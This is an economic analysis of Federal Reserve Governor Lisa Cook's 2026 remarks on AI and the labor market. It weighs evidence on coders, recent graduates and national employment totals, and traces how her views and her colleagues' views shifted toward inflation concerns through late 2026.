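| Explanation | Coders | Recent graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Probably a large part of the decline in 2022 and 2023, less since | Part of the general slowdown in hiring |
| End of the tech boom | The best explanation for the size of the early fall | Little outside tech |
| Section 174 | Plausible, size unknown | Very little |
| Remote work | A shift from junior to senior coders, not fewer coders overall | About 0.4 points of unemployment by 2022–2025, on one estimate |
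| Offshoring | Plausible but largely untested | Plausible but largely untested |
| General hiring slowdown | Too small, since software ads fell much further than others | Probably the largest single cause |
| Education | Little direct evidence | Plausible, but hard to separate from AI |

Higher interest rates, the tech bust and the tax rule all hit software companies in 2022, and together they could explain most of the early decline in coding jobs without AI. Software job ads began to recover in 2025, but mostly for senior roles. Higher rates, a tax on research and overstaffing would all give employers reasons to hire fewer coders, but none explains why the recovery would leave out beginners. Remote work or AI might explain that.

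Causes specific to software can't explain much of the rise in graduate unemployment, because most graduates work in other industries. According to the Economic Policy Institute, only about one in ten college-educated workers is in a high-tech industry. A general shortage of job openings affects all graduates, and it accounts for more of the rise in their unemployment than any other factor Rodgers and Kassens measured. It doesn't explain the difference between graduates and other young workers. The remaining possible explanations for that difference are remote work, education and AI, which affect many of the same jobs.

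## Why national totals barely moved

Nine months after Cook said it was too soon to see an AI transition in national totals, they still didn't show one. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, lower than when she spoke, and layoffs were near historic lows. But the groups she named are small. Growth in coding jobs could slow by three percentage points a year, and young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI could fall by a tenth, without noticeably changing the national figures. Studies of the whole workforce are good evidence against large job losses from AI, but not against losses of this size.

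### The labor market when Cook spoke

The 4.3 percent unemployment rate that Cook cited was for January 2026. It came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published 13 days before her speech. The rate had been 4.0 percent a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people had since risen by about 500,000. Unemployment was still low by past standards. In Miami, Cook had noted that the rate averaged 6.2 percent over the 50 years before the pandemic.

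Employers were dismissing few people but also hiring few. In December 2025 they hired 5.3 million people and laid off or discharged 1.8 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026) describes the labor market of 2025 as "low hire, low fire."

Job growth was much weaker than the unemployment rate implied. The Bureau's annual revision cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, an average of only 15,000 a month. Health care added 33,000 a month, so the rest of the economy lost about 18,000 a month.

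As in November 2025, Cook attributed the slow growth largely to immigration policy and demographics, which had reduced the supply of workers. She added that demand had eased roughly in line with supply, so low unemployment did not reflect strong demand.

A rough calculation shows how much supply matters. If the population aged 16 and over grows by $\Delta P$ a month, a share $p$ of it works or looks for work, and the unemployment rate is $u$, then the number of extra jobs that keeps the rate steady is

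$$\Delta P \times p \times (1-u).$$

In November 2026 this was 117,000 × 0.618 × 0.96, or about 69,000 jobs a month. If aging also lowers participation by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the requirement drops to about 47,000. That matches the average monthly gain for September to November, which economist Dean Baker considers enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is near zero, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

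A steady unemployment rate is weak evidence that AI has left demand for workers unchanged, because a drop in the supply of workers can offset a drop in demand. If the population were growing twice as fast, the same hiring would leave tens of thousands more people unemployed each month.

### From February to November 2026

The first monthly report after the speech showed a weaker labor market, with unemployment rising to 4.4 percent in February and the economy losing more than 90,000 jobs, according to the Center for American Progress' *Immigrants make the labor market great* (2026). The labor market then improved. The November figures below come from the latest edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on December 4, and the October figures from Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026).

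| Measure | Latest when Cook spoke | Latest in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% (January) | 4.0% (November) |
| Unemployment rate, people 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree | 2.9% (January) | 2.4% (November) |
| Average monthly payroll growth | 15,000 (2025) | 67,000 (year to October) |
| Hires, as a share of employment | 3.3% (December) | 3.4% (October) |
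| Layoffs and discharges, as a share of employment | 1.1% (December) | 1.0% (October) |
| Participation rate | 62.5% (January) | 61.8% (November, new weights) |

Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, though economists had expected a gain of about 86,000. Either change would be too small to be statistically significant, since the Bureau's threshold for a monthly change is about 122,000.

Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, correctly explains that the unemployment rate fell in November because people left the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 that month. Rainey also reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year, but most people would misread that figure.

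In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began weighting its household survey, the CPS, to new population estimates without revising earlier months. The Bureau's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) estimates that the new weights alone removed 1.4 million people from the labor force and lowered the participation rate by 0.4 points. They left the unemployment rate unchanged. More than half of the 0.7-point fall in participation in the table is therefore an artifact of the new weights.

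After a rough correction for the new weights, the labor force grew by about 400,000 in the year to November 2026, as employment rose by about 1.3 million and unemployment fell by about 900,000. People giving up on work can't explain the improvement over the year, even if they explain the last 0.1-point drop in the unemployment rate.

Most of the fall in unemployment was among people who had recently lost or begun looking for work. The number unemployed for less than five weeks dropped by 623,000 over the year, while the number unemployed for at least 27 weeks stayed at about 1.9 million. The long-term unemployed made up 28 percent of the unemployed in November, compared with 25 percent in January. This is consistent with few people losing jobs but those who need one still searching for a long time, as in the studies of graduates and workers from exposed occupations.

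New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the week of Thanksgiving, the lowest since 1969, according to *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (ABC News, 2026). Claims are erratic in holiday weeks, but *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) reports that the four-week average was also low, at 194,000. These figures are strong evidence against a wave of layoffs, but they leave out graduates looking for a first job.

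Job openings also rose in industries where many jobs are exposed to AI. Irwin reports October gains of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. However, the national hiring rate didn't change. In November, employment in financial activities was 129,000 below its May 2025 peak, and the sector had not begun to regain the jobs it had lost.

### The arithmetic of small groups

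A group's effect on total employment is its share of the total multiplied by its own change. Coders hold about 3.7 percent of US jobs, and Crane and Soto estimate that their growth slowed by about 3 points a year relative to their colleagues'. The effect on total employment is

$$0.037 \times 3 \approx 0.11 \text{ percent a year}.$$

That is about 175,000 jobs a year, or just under 15,000 a month. The smallest monthly change in payrolls that the Bureau can distinguish from zero is about eight times as large. Even the cumulative shortfall, which Crane and Soto put at roughly 500,000 coding jobs after three years, is smaller than the Bureau's last annual revision, which lowered the payroll count for March 2025 by 898,000.

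But 15,000 jobs a month is about what the whole economy added in an average month of 2025. If coding had kept growing at its old pace without drawing workers from other jobs, total job growth that year would have been about twice as fast. So a shock that is tiny compared with total employment can still be large compared with job growth. Even then, it would have been impossible to identify in the total, because so many other things affect it.

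The effect on unemployment is even smaller unless all 500,000 people who would have become coders are unemployed, which would raise the national rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If three quarters of them had found other work or left the labor force, the rate would be less than 0.1 points higher.

The same arithmetic applies to the young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed in the ADP payroll records. Losses in exposed jobs took about 6.3 points off the age group's employment, but growth in less exposed jobs reduced the net fall to about 2 percent. Since the group made up 7.4 percent of the sample, this lowered the sample's total employment by only 0.15 percent over more than three and a half years. Without the growth in less exposed jobs, the loss would have been 0.47 percent. Both figures are small compared with the sample's overall growth of about 6 percent.

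Job losses among coders and young workers can't be added together, because young developers belong to both groups. The ADP sample also isn't representative of the country, and national surveys suggest a smaller gap for young workers. For both reasons, the combined effect on national totals is smaller than the sum of the two losses.

### Studies of the whole workforce

Several researchers have looked for an aggregate effect without singling out coders or young people. At the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to see whether Americans were moving between occupations unusually fast. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the jobs at greatest risk would shrink. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs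 apocalypse for now*, reports broad stability.

A later Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, reports that over three years the mix of occupations changed about as fast as it did after 1984, when computers were spreading commercially, and after 1996, when the internet was. The change did not speed up after ChatGPT came out.

A standard way to measure such change is to add up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring their signs, and divide by two:

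$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|s_{i,\text{after}} - s_{i,\text{before}}\right|.$$

Here $s_i$ is occupation $i$'s share of all jobs, and $D$ is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. One percentage point of $D$ is about 1.6 million workers. If 500,000 workers left coding for other occupations, $D$ would rise by about 0.3 points, so a test like this is suited to finding disruptions that move a million workers or more.

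A test based on changes in the occupational mix could even give the wrong result for coders, because slower growth in coding jobs made the mix more stable. Before ChatGPT, coding jobs grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than private employment, which raised coders' share of all jobs by about 0.13 percentage points a year. Afterwards they grew only about 0.2 points faster, and their share nearly stopped rising. Such a test also ignores age. If a company replaces a 23-year-old developer with one aged 45, the share of developers stays the same.

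Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, compared unemployment instead. Using the CPS, they found in 2025 that it had risen less among workers in occupations exposed to AI than among other workers. Brookings notes that this was broadly true with several different exposure scores.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), extends the comparison into 2026. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the quintile most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. The increase was slightly smaller in the most exposed quintile, whereas large job losses to AI would have made it larger there.

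If this comparison has the same limit as Massenkoff and McCrory's similar test, about one percentage point, it could barely detect an extra point of unemployment among a fifth of the labor force. That increase would add about 340,000 unemployed people, or 0.2 points to the national rate.

The result also depends on measuring increases in percentage points. Exposed workers usually have lower unemployment, so the same increase in points is proportionally larger for them. If the unemployment rate started at a hypothetical 2 percent for the most exposed workers and 6 percent for the least exposed, SIEPR's increases would raise it by 39 percent in the first group and 14 percent in the second. Neither comparison is clearly the right one, but a general slowdown usually adds more points to unemployment rates that are already high, so similar increases may mean that exposed workers did worse than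 they normally would.

The choice of exposure score may also matter. SIEPR uses one published in 2021, before ChatGPT. Ahn and Carollo, who used scores designed for language models, found larger increases in exposed jobs, and so did Kaymak. The finding that exposed workers have fared no worse is therefore less settled than it was in 2025.

Bharat Chandar, one of the economists who wrote the ADP study, had used household survey data in June 2025 to track employment in exposed occupations. SIEPR cites this work and the Budget Lab's as evidence that employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable. Chandar's earlier result is consistent with the ADP study because it combines all ages.

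The ADP records show how little a drop among young workers would affect such a test. Young people's job losses in the two most exposed quintiles equaled 0.47 percent of total employment in the sample. Those quintiles contain at least 38 percent of total employment, so the losses lowered employment in them by at most 1.2 percent. Employment across all ages in the most exposed quintile still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues call a possible mild slowdown.

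A change that small would be hard to detect in a household survey. The Bureau considers a monthly change in total employment in the CPS statistically significant only if it exceeds about 650,000, or 0.4 percent of the total. Researchers can detect smaller changes by averaging many months, but estimates for individual occupations are noisier than the total, and those for narrow age groups within occupations are noisier still.

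### People missing from the unemployment rate

Even if the unemployment rate were measured perfectly, it might not reflect much of a decline in entry-level hiring. Atkinson and Yamco found that fewer young people were going straight into exposed jobs, but those who don't won't necessarily become unemployed. Suppose employers stop filling 100,000 entry-level jobs. If 50,000 of the people who would have had them take other work, 30,000 stay in school without looking for a job, and 20,000 look for one, the unemployment rate rises by about 0.01 percentage points.

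The share of the population with a job is a useful check because it falls when people go without jobs, whether or not they are searching. It fell from 59.6 percent in November 2025 to 59.3 percent a year later, but the new population weights lowered the later figure by about 0.5 percentage points, so on a comparable basis the share rose slightly.

The Bureau also counts people who aren't looking for work but want a job. Their number fell from 5.8 million in January to 5.5 million in November. The number of discouraged workers, who believe there are no jobs for them, fell from 475,000 to 328,000. The number working part time because they couldn't find full-time work or their hours had been cut fell from 4.9 million to 4.5 million. The change in weights makes these comparisons approximate, but if more people were being shut out of work, at least some of these numbers should have risen.

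None of these measures captures graduates who work full time in jobs that don't use their degrees. The New York Fed's underemployment figures do, but many graduates were underemployed decades before generative AI, so those figures can't be used to count the people AI has displaced.

### No effect or no detectable effect

SIEPR notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could push unemployment to 20 percent. That would mean about 34 million unemployed people, compared with 6.9 million in November. The prediction was about the future, so it hasn't failed, but nothing in the national totals suggests that unemployment had begun to move in that direction.

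National totals can't show whether AI has eliminated no jobs or a few hundred thousand. They also record only the net result of losses and gains. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing, which had added 117,000 jobs since December 2025. If AI spending created some of those jobs while AI tools reduced office hiring, total employment could stay about the same even though many people's prospects had changed.

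The same limits would have applied if unemployment had risen. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal trends affect the unemployment rate and benefit claims, which makes it hard to attribute a change in either to AI. The 4.0 percent unemployment rate therefore doesn't settle whether Cook was right, and a rate of 5 percent in November wouldn't have either.

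Her statement that it was "too soon" accurately described the data, but it also implies that an effect exists and will become visible later. The totals don't support that implication, so the case for it depends on the evidence about coders and young workers.

The effect would show up in national totals much sooner if it spread to more occupations than if it continued only among coders. At 0.11 percent a year, the coder slowdown would take about nine years to lower total employment by 1 percent. If growth slowed by 3 points a year across a fifth of all jobs, the economy would have about 1 million fewer jobs after one year than it otherwise would. That is a loss of more than 80,000 jobs a month, enough to cancel the average monthly payroll gain in the year to October 2026.

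## How the evidence was read in February 2026 and since

News coverage made Cook's statement sound more definite than it was. Other Federal Reserve officials had so far seen little effect of AI on jobs, although some thought one might be coming. By autumn, Cook and several of her colleagues were more worried that spending on AI was pushing up prices. Her later comments on jobs are compatible with her February statement but more cautious.

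### How news reports changed the wording

According to Reuters' *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise*, AI "has triggered a generational shift" in the labor market, which implies that the large change had already happened. Cook said the country appeared to be "approaching" a major reorganization of work. Reuters had some grounds for its version, because she also spoke of evidence that the transition "has commenced." The most natural reading of her two sentences is that the change had begun but most of it was still to come.

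Other outlets repeated the phrase. Wallstreetcn's *Federal Reserve Governor warns* (2026) attributes it to Cook as something she "believes" and changes what she said about graduates.

| | Cook's text | Reuters | Wallstreetcn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the change | Begun, with a major reorganization approaching | AI "has triggered" a generational shift | AI "has triggered" a generational shift |
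| Young workers | Higher unemployment among recent graduates | Difficulty finding entry-level jobs | Higher unemployment among recent graduates |
| AI's role in their trouble | Unemployment rose "at a time when" some employers were using AI | Evidence that the transition has begun | Unemployment rose "partly because" some employers were using AI |
| Reassuring figures | Unemployment of 4.3 percent, few layoffs | Left out | Unemployment of 4.3 percent, few layoffs |

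The most serious change is the phrase "partly because", which implies that one thing caused another when the two only happened at the same time. Cook had avoided making that causal claim, and the research on graduates still doesn't firmly support it.

Reuters' phrase about entry-level jobs arguably describes the labor market better than Cook's own wording, since studies attribute the rise in graduates' unemployment mainly to slower hiring. But it covers a wider group than her wording did. Many people looking for entry-level jobs have no degree, and in the New York Fed's figures, unemployment among young workers without a degree had fallen.

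Some coverage was more careful. investingLive wrote that AI "could trigger" the reorganization and kept the caveat that it was too early to see effects in the aggregate. Curran's Bloomberg report, *Cook says Fed may not be able to counter AI-driven job loss*, quotes Cook's sentence on graduates in full. Its headline could still suggest that AI had already caused large job losses, whereas her warning about interest rates was conditional.

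Curran also reports that, in the panel discussion after the speech, Cook said she thought it might take five to 10 years for AI's impact to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics. That estimate is about output per hour of work, not about when jobs will disappear. A company can stop hiring juniors long before AI measurably raises output per hour across the economy.

### Why the cause of unemployment matters for interest rates

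Cook's warning that rate cuts might not fix unemployment caused by AI depends on the concept of slack, meaning labor the economy could put to work without pushing up inflation. Weak demand creates slack, but AI may raise unemployment without creating any.

The Phillips curve, a standard relationship between unemployment and inflation, shows the difference:

$$\pi = \pi^e - \kappa\,(u - u^*).$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is expected inflation, and $u$ is the unemployment rate. The natural rate $u^*$ is the unemployment rate at which there is no slack, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly inflation responds to slack. Suppose people expect inflation of 2 percent, the natural rate is 4.3 percent and $\kappa$ is 0.3. If weak demand raises unemployment to 5.3 percent, inflation falls to 1.7 percent. The Fed can cut interest rates until unemployment returns to 4.3 percent and inflation to 2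 percent.

Now suppose AI raises the natural rate itself to 5.3 percent because displaced workers take longer to find suitable work. Unemployment is again 5.3 percent, but there is no slack and inflation stays at 2 percent. If the Fed cuts interest rates until unemployment is 4.3 percent, inflation rises to 2.3 percent, and it will keep rising if people start to expect higher inflation. Cook argued that in this situation education and workforce programs may do more good than monetary policy because they can target the people affected.

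The unemployment among graduates that Cook cited was too small a problem to create this dilemma. Atkinson and Yamco's estimate of the young people missing from AI-exposed jobs implies that these people added less than 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate. In the example above, misjudging the cause of that increase would change inflation by at most 0.03 points. Cook was warning about a much larger displacement, which had not happened.

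The Fed may struggle to recognize Cook's scenario, a productivity boom with rising unemployment, if it happens. She estimates that the boom could take five to 10 years to appear in the statistics. Policymakers would have to decide whether AI had caused a rise in unemployment without seeing the productivity gains that would help identify the cause.

Cook also thought the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates the economy nor slows it, might be higher than before the pandemic, because companies were investing heavily in data centers and chips even though borrowing was fairly expensive. If the neutral rate rises from 3 to 3.5 percent, for example, a policy rate of 3.5 percent no longer restrains spending. She added that the neutral rate could fall again once the productivity gains arrive, or if AI shifts income toward well-off consumers. For the near term, both of her points were arguments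 against relying on rate cuts. Curran reports that investors at the time still expected the Fed's next move to be a cut, though not before midyear.

### How other Fed officials read the evidence

A week before Cook spoke, Michael Barr, also a Fed governor, drew a less reassuring conclusion from the same January employment report in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (Barr, 2026). Like Cook, he noted that unemployment was close to its long-run level and that employers were laying off few people. But job creation and labor force growth had both been near zero in 2025. He called this a "delicate balance" that left the labor market especially vulnerable to shocks.

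Barr's concern follows from the formula for the unemployment rate, $s/(s+f)$, where $s$ is the monthly separation rate and $f$ is the share of the unemployed who find work each month. The same increase in layoffs raises unemployment more when hiring is slow. Increasing $s$ from 1 to 1.2 percent adds about 0.7 points to the unemployment rate when $f$ is 25 percent, and about 0.9 points when $f$ is 20 percent. Low layoffs reassured Cook, but an AI shock of a given size would do more harm when hiring is also slow.

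Campbell (2026), in *Barr*, reports that by late September Barr still thought AI had not yet had a material impact on the labor market, but urged governments and businesses to prepare for one. This doesn't contradict Cook's February statement, since there could still be small effects on coders or graduates. But Barr emphasized future job losses, while Cook had emphasized a transition already under way. In November, Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, discussed who gains and who loses from AI, a subject Cook had mentioned only for its effect on the neutral rate.

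Governor Christopher Waller, speaking the same day as Cook, sounded more skeptical. He was responding to a report by Citrini Research, a little-known firm, on the damage AI might do to the economy. The report had helped send stocks down the day before, with software, delivery, payment and financial companies all losing value, according to Wallstreetcn. Waller called the report's claims about employment overstated and said of AI, "It's not going to replace us as human beings." He was addressing an extreme scenario about the future, not the data on coders and graduates. His view is compatible with Cook's, because demand for junior coders can weaken without AI replacing most workers.

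On November 12, Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, compared AI with earlier technologies in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum* (Daly 2026). She showed labor productivity growth over more than a century as a 10-year moving average. Electrification had given it a large and lasting boost, and the internet a smaller one. Daly saw no sign yet that AI would exceed electrification, despite enthusiasts' predictions.

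A 10-year average responds slowly to change. If productivity growth rose by one percentage point and stayed there, the average would be only 0.2 points higher after two years. Daly's chart is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weak evidence about whether a transformation has started, which was Cook's claim. It also doesn't show how AI has affected particular groups of workers.

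Vice Chair Philip Jefferson also discussed productivity on November 13, in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on new technology, old questions* (Jefferson, 2026). Six days later he told a conference of Brazil's central bank that AI affects demand and supply at different times. Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, reports that Jefferson thought building data centers was already raising demand and inflation, while productivity gains might lower inflation only later, though he gave no date for those gains.

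While the construction boom lasts, AI may be creating jobs for electricians and builders and giving the Fed a reason to raise interest rates. Higher rates tend to reduce hiring, and a lack of hiring is what keeps graduates out of work. AI could therefore hurt young job seekers through monetary policy even if it did none of the work they would be hired to do.

### Warsh and the task force

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair after Cook's February speech, had presented AI mainly as a way for the economy to grow faster without more inflation, which could justify lower interest rates. He was more tentative at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August, where he asked whether AI would cause a large, lasting rise in productivity and, if so, when. Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, notes that Warsh gave no definite answers.

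On November 16, he spent more time on the dangers than in earlier speeches, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Warsh named widespread job loss as a possible result of AI. He also described another way in which AI could raise unemployment. If investments in it turn out to be less profitable than companies expect, share prices could fall and the economy could slow down. Fed staff have begun to work through different scenarios. (Warsh speaks of "SI" because a presidential order requires federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence".)

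An AI investment bust would raise unemployment by reducing demand, leaving slack in the economy, so rate cuts would help. In Cook's scenario, where AI succeeds and displaces workers, cuts may only add to inflation. A rise in unemployment among software developers could come from either, since the companies that employ them build AI, use it and depend on investors' enthusiasm for it.

Warsh's speech opened a conference held by a task force he had set up to study AI, productivity and jobs. Its members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work with Anthropic. All three know the technology industry well, but they have professional ties to companies that stand to profit from AI. Their recommendations are due by the end of 2026.

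In late November, task force participants still disagreed about how much AI would change employment and growth, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report. Warsh asked whether the benefits would go to workers, to consumers through lower prices, or to the owners of capital.

### Economists who went further than Cook, or less far

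Some researchers went further than Cook and named AI as a cause, among them Smith at the Dallas Fed and Borovičková and Macaluso at the Richmond Fed. Others went less far than she did, with Iscenko and Curto Millet mainly blaming interest rates and Rodgers and Kassens the business cycle. Few on either side deny that young people were finding it harder to enter jobs exposed to AI.

Bharat Chandar, who helped write the best-known study of those young workers, takes a middle position. At a town hall covered by San José Spotlight, he described the slowdown in hiring but cautioned that it was hard to separate AI from other causes such as remote work. Cook's remarks about graduates were similar, but she included no competing explanation in her paragraph of evidence.

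Ben Hyman, whose team tracks unemployment claims in California, was similarly cautious. In a June 2026 release from the California Governor's Office (2026), he said he saw no "evidence of large-scale AI-related layoffs" in the state, but that particular regions and sectors showed patterns worth monitoring.

The California data showed no large disproportionate increase in claims from exposed workers of any age group. This suggests a limit to how far the transition had gone, but it doesn't contradict Cook's examples or the payroll evidence on young workers, because those concern hiring more than layoffs.

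### What Cook said in May

Cook spoke about AI and jobs again on May 27 at Stanford University. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026), she repeated her February sentence that the country "appear[ed] to be approaching" the most significant reorganization of work in generations, but changed the wording to "could be approaching."

She also said that job losses from AI could come before job gains, but that "we do not have conclusive evidence of this occurring yet." In February she had said that evidence of the transition "has emerged." The two statements are compatible, because evidence can exist without being conclusive and a transition can begin with slower hiring rather than job losses. But her Stanford remarks would have left a listener less convinced that a transition had begun, and her account of the labor market there mentioned neither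 coders nor recent graduates.

Cook described the labor market as largely stable. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in April, the same as she had cited in February and in line with estimates of the natural rate. She saw no slack. She suggested that uncertainty might be one reason employers were hiring so little, an explanation that does not involve AI doing the work.

Cook also said that more businesses were adopting AI, but that many had not yet used it to change how they organized work. Many of the businesses she heard from expected fundamental changes later. In a Federal Reserve survey of small businesses, the vast majority reported that AI had not changed their labor costs. Small businesses are a poor guide to what is happening to junior office jobs, since large companies adopt AI more often. Even so, the survey makes it unlikely that AI was already reorganizing work across the economy.

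Cook gave more attention to inflation. Prices had risen by an estimated 3.8 percent over the year to April, nearly twice the Fed's target. The conflict in Iran was the main cause, because it had raised gasoline prices, but investment in AI was also raising prices. Chips and software cost more, wages in specialized construction trades had picked up, and electricity and water prices had each risen by about 5 percent in a year. Companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-center plans but had carried out only a small part of them. Cook favored leaving interest rates unchanged but was prepared to raise them if inflation did not start to fall, or to lower them if the labor market deteriorated.

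### From jobs to inflation

In August, Cook still hoped that the inflationary pressure from tariffs, the war and AI investment might ease, according to The Standard's *Feds Cook ready to raise rates if inflation doesnt start easing*. Inflation did not fall fast enough, and in September she joined a unanimous vote to raise the policy rate by a quarter point, the Fed's first increase in three years.

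Officials disagreed about whether lowering inflation would reduce employment. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warned that bringing inflation back to target quickly would mean "pushing employment below target." Warsh didn't believe the Fed needed to harm the labor market. Rugaber (2026) points out in *Federal Reserve official says fighting inflation likely to be 'painful'* that inflation fell after the steep rate increases of 2022 and 2023 without a significant rise in unemployment.

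But researchers are still trying to separate the effects of those increases on hiring from the effects of AI. If hiring of young office workers weakens in 2027, the new rate increases will again be a possible explanation alongside AI.

Cook gave her own view on September 28 at Oakland Tech Week (Cook 2026, *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy*). In Irwin's paraphrase, she saw limited evidence that AI was causing widespread disruption in the labor market. Cook noted that unemployment was trending down and thought the labor market could withstand further rate increases.

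Her main subject was prices. She expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly "within the next few years," but not in time to offset the pressure building in 2026. That sounds sooner than the five to 10 years she mentioned in February. She may have become more optimistic, or she may think that AI can lower some prices before its effects appear in economy-wide productivity statistics.

Cook did not want the Fed to respond to every price that AI raised. If chips and computers become expensive because AI companies are buying them, supply should eventually catch up, and interest rates are too blunt a tool to help. She was more concerned that data centers compete with the rest of the economy for construction workers and energy, which can raise prices everywhere. On October 1 she called this inflationary push one of her main worries for 2027 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary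 push as a top 2027 risk*).

By November 20 Cook sounded more urgent. At the Chilean central bank's annual conference, where she gave *Speech by Governor Cook on the U.S. economy in global context* (Cook, 2026), she argued that the Fed did not have the "luxury" of being patient about inflation, according to *Gobernadora de la Fed, Lisa Cook, destacó que Chile está en una* (Arancibia, 2026).

### Whether she changed her mind

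Cook's September assessment fits her February statement, because one would expect limited evidence of *widespread* disruption if AI had affected only certain occupations and it was too soon to see effects in national totals. She had also said in February that nobody yet knew how intense the transition would be. By September, it had not been intense enough to disturb the labor market as a whole.

Her concern about inflation is also consistent with the two points she made about monetary policy in February. She first discussed unemployment that rate cuts could not cure, but that problem did not arise, because national unemployment fell. She then suggested that AI investment was supporting demand and might have raised the neutral rate, and higher inflation made this the more urgent point.

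The May speech comes closer to a revision. Cook's wording was more tentative, and she no longer mentioned the two groups she had used as evidence in her account of the labor market. Crane and Soto's study had since found that coder employment was still growing, which would have made it harder to repeat that demand for coders had "declined." The study may have influenced her, but it is at least as likely that rising inflation left her less time to discuss small groups of workers. The May speech's phrase "no conclusive evidence" summarizes the research more accurately than the February paragraph did, and is closer to the standard of evidence she had set in November 2025.

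Cook was confident that the labor market could bear higher rates because of national figures, which are a poor guide to conditions for coders or graduates. People looking for a first job depend on new hiring, so they are likely to suffer early if higher rates reduce it. The groups she named in February may therefore be less able to withstand the increases than the labor market as a whole.
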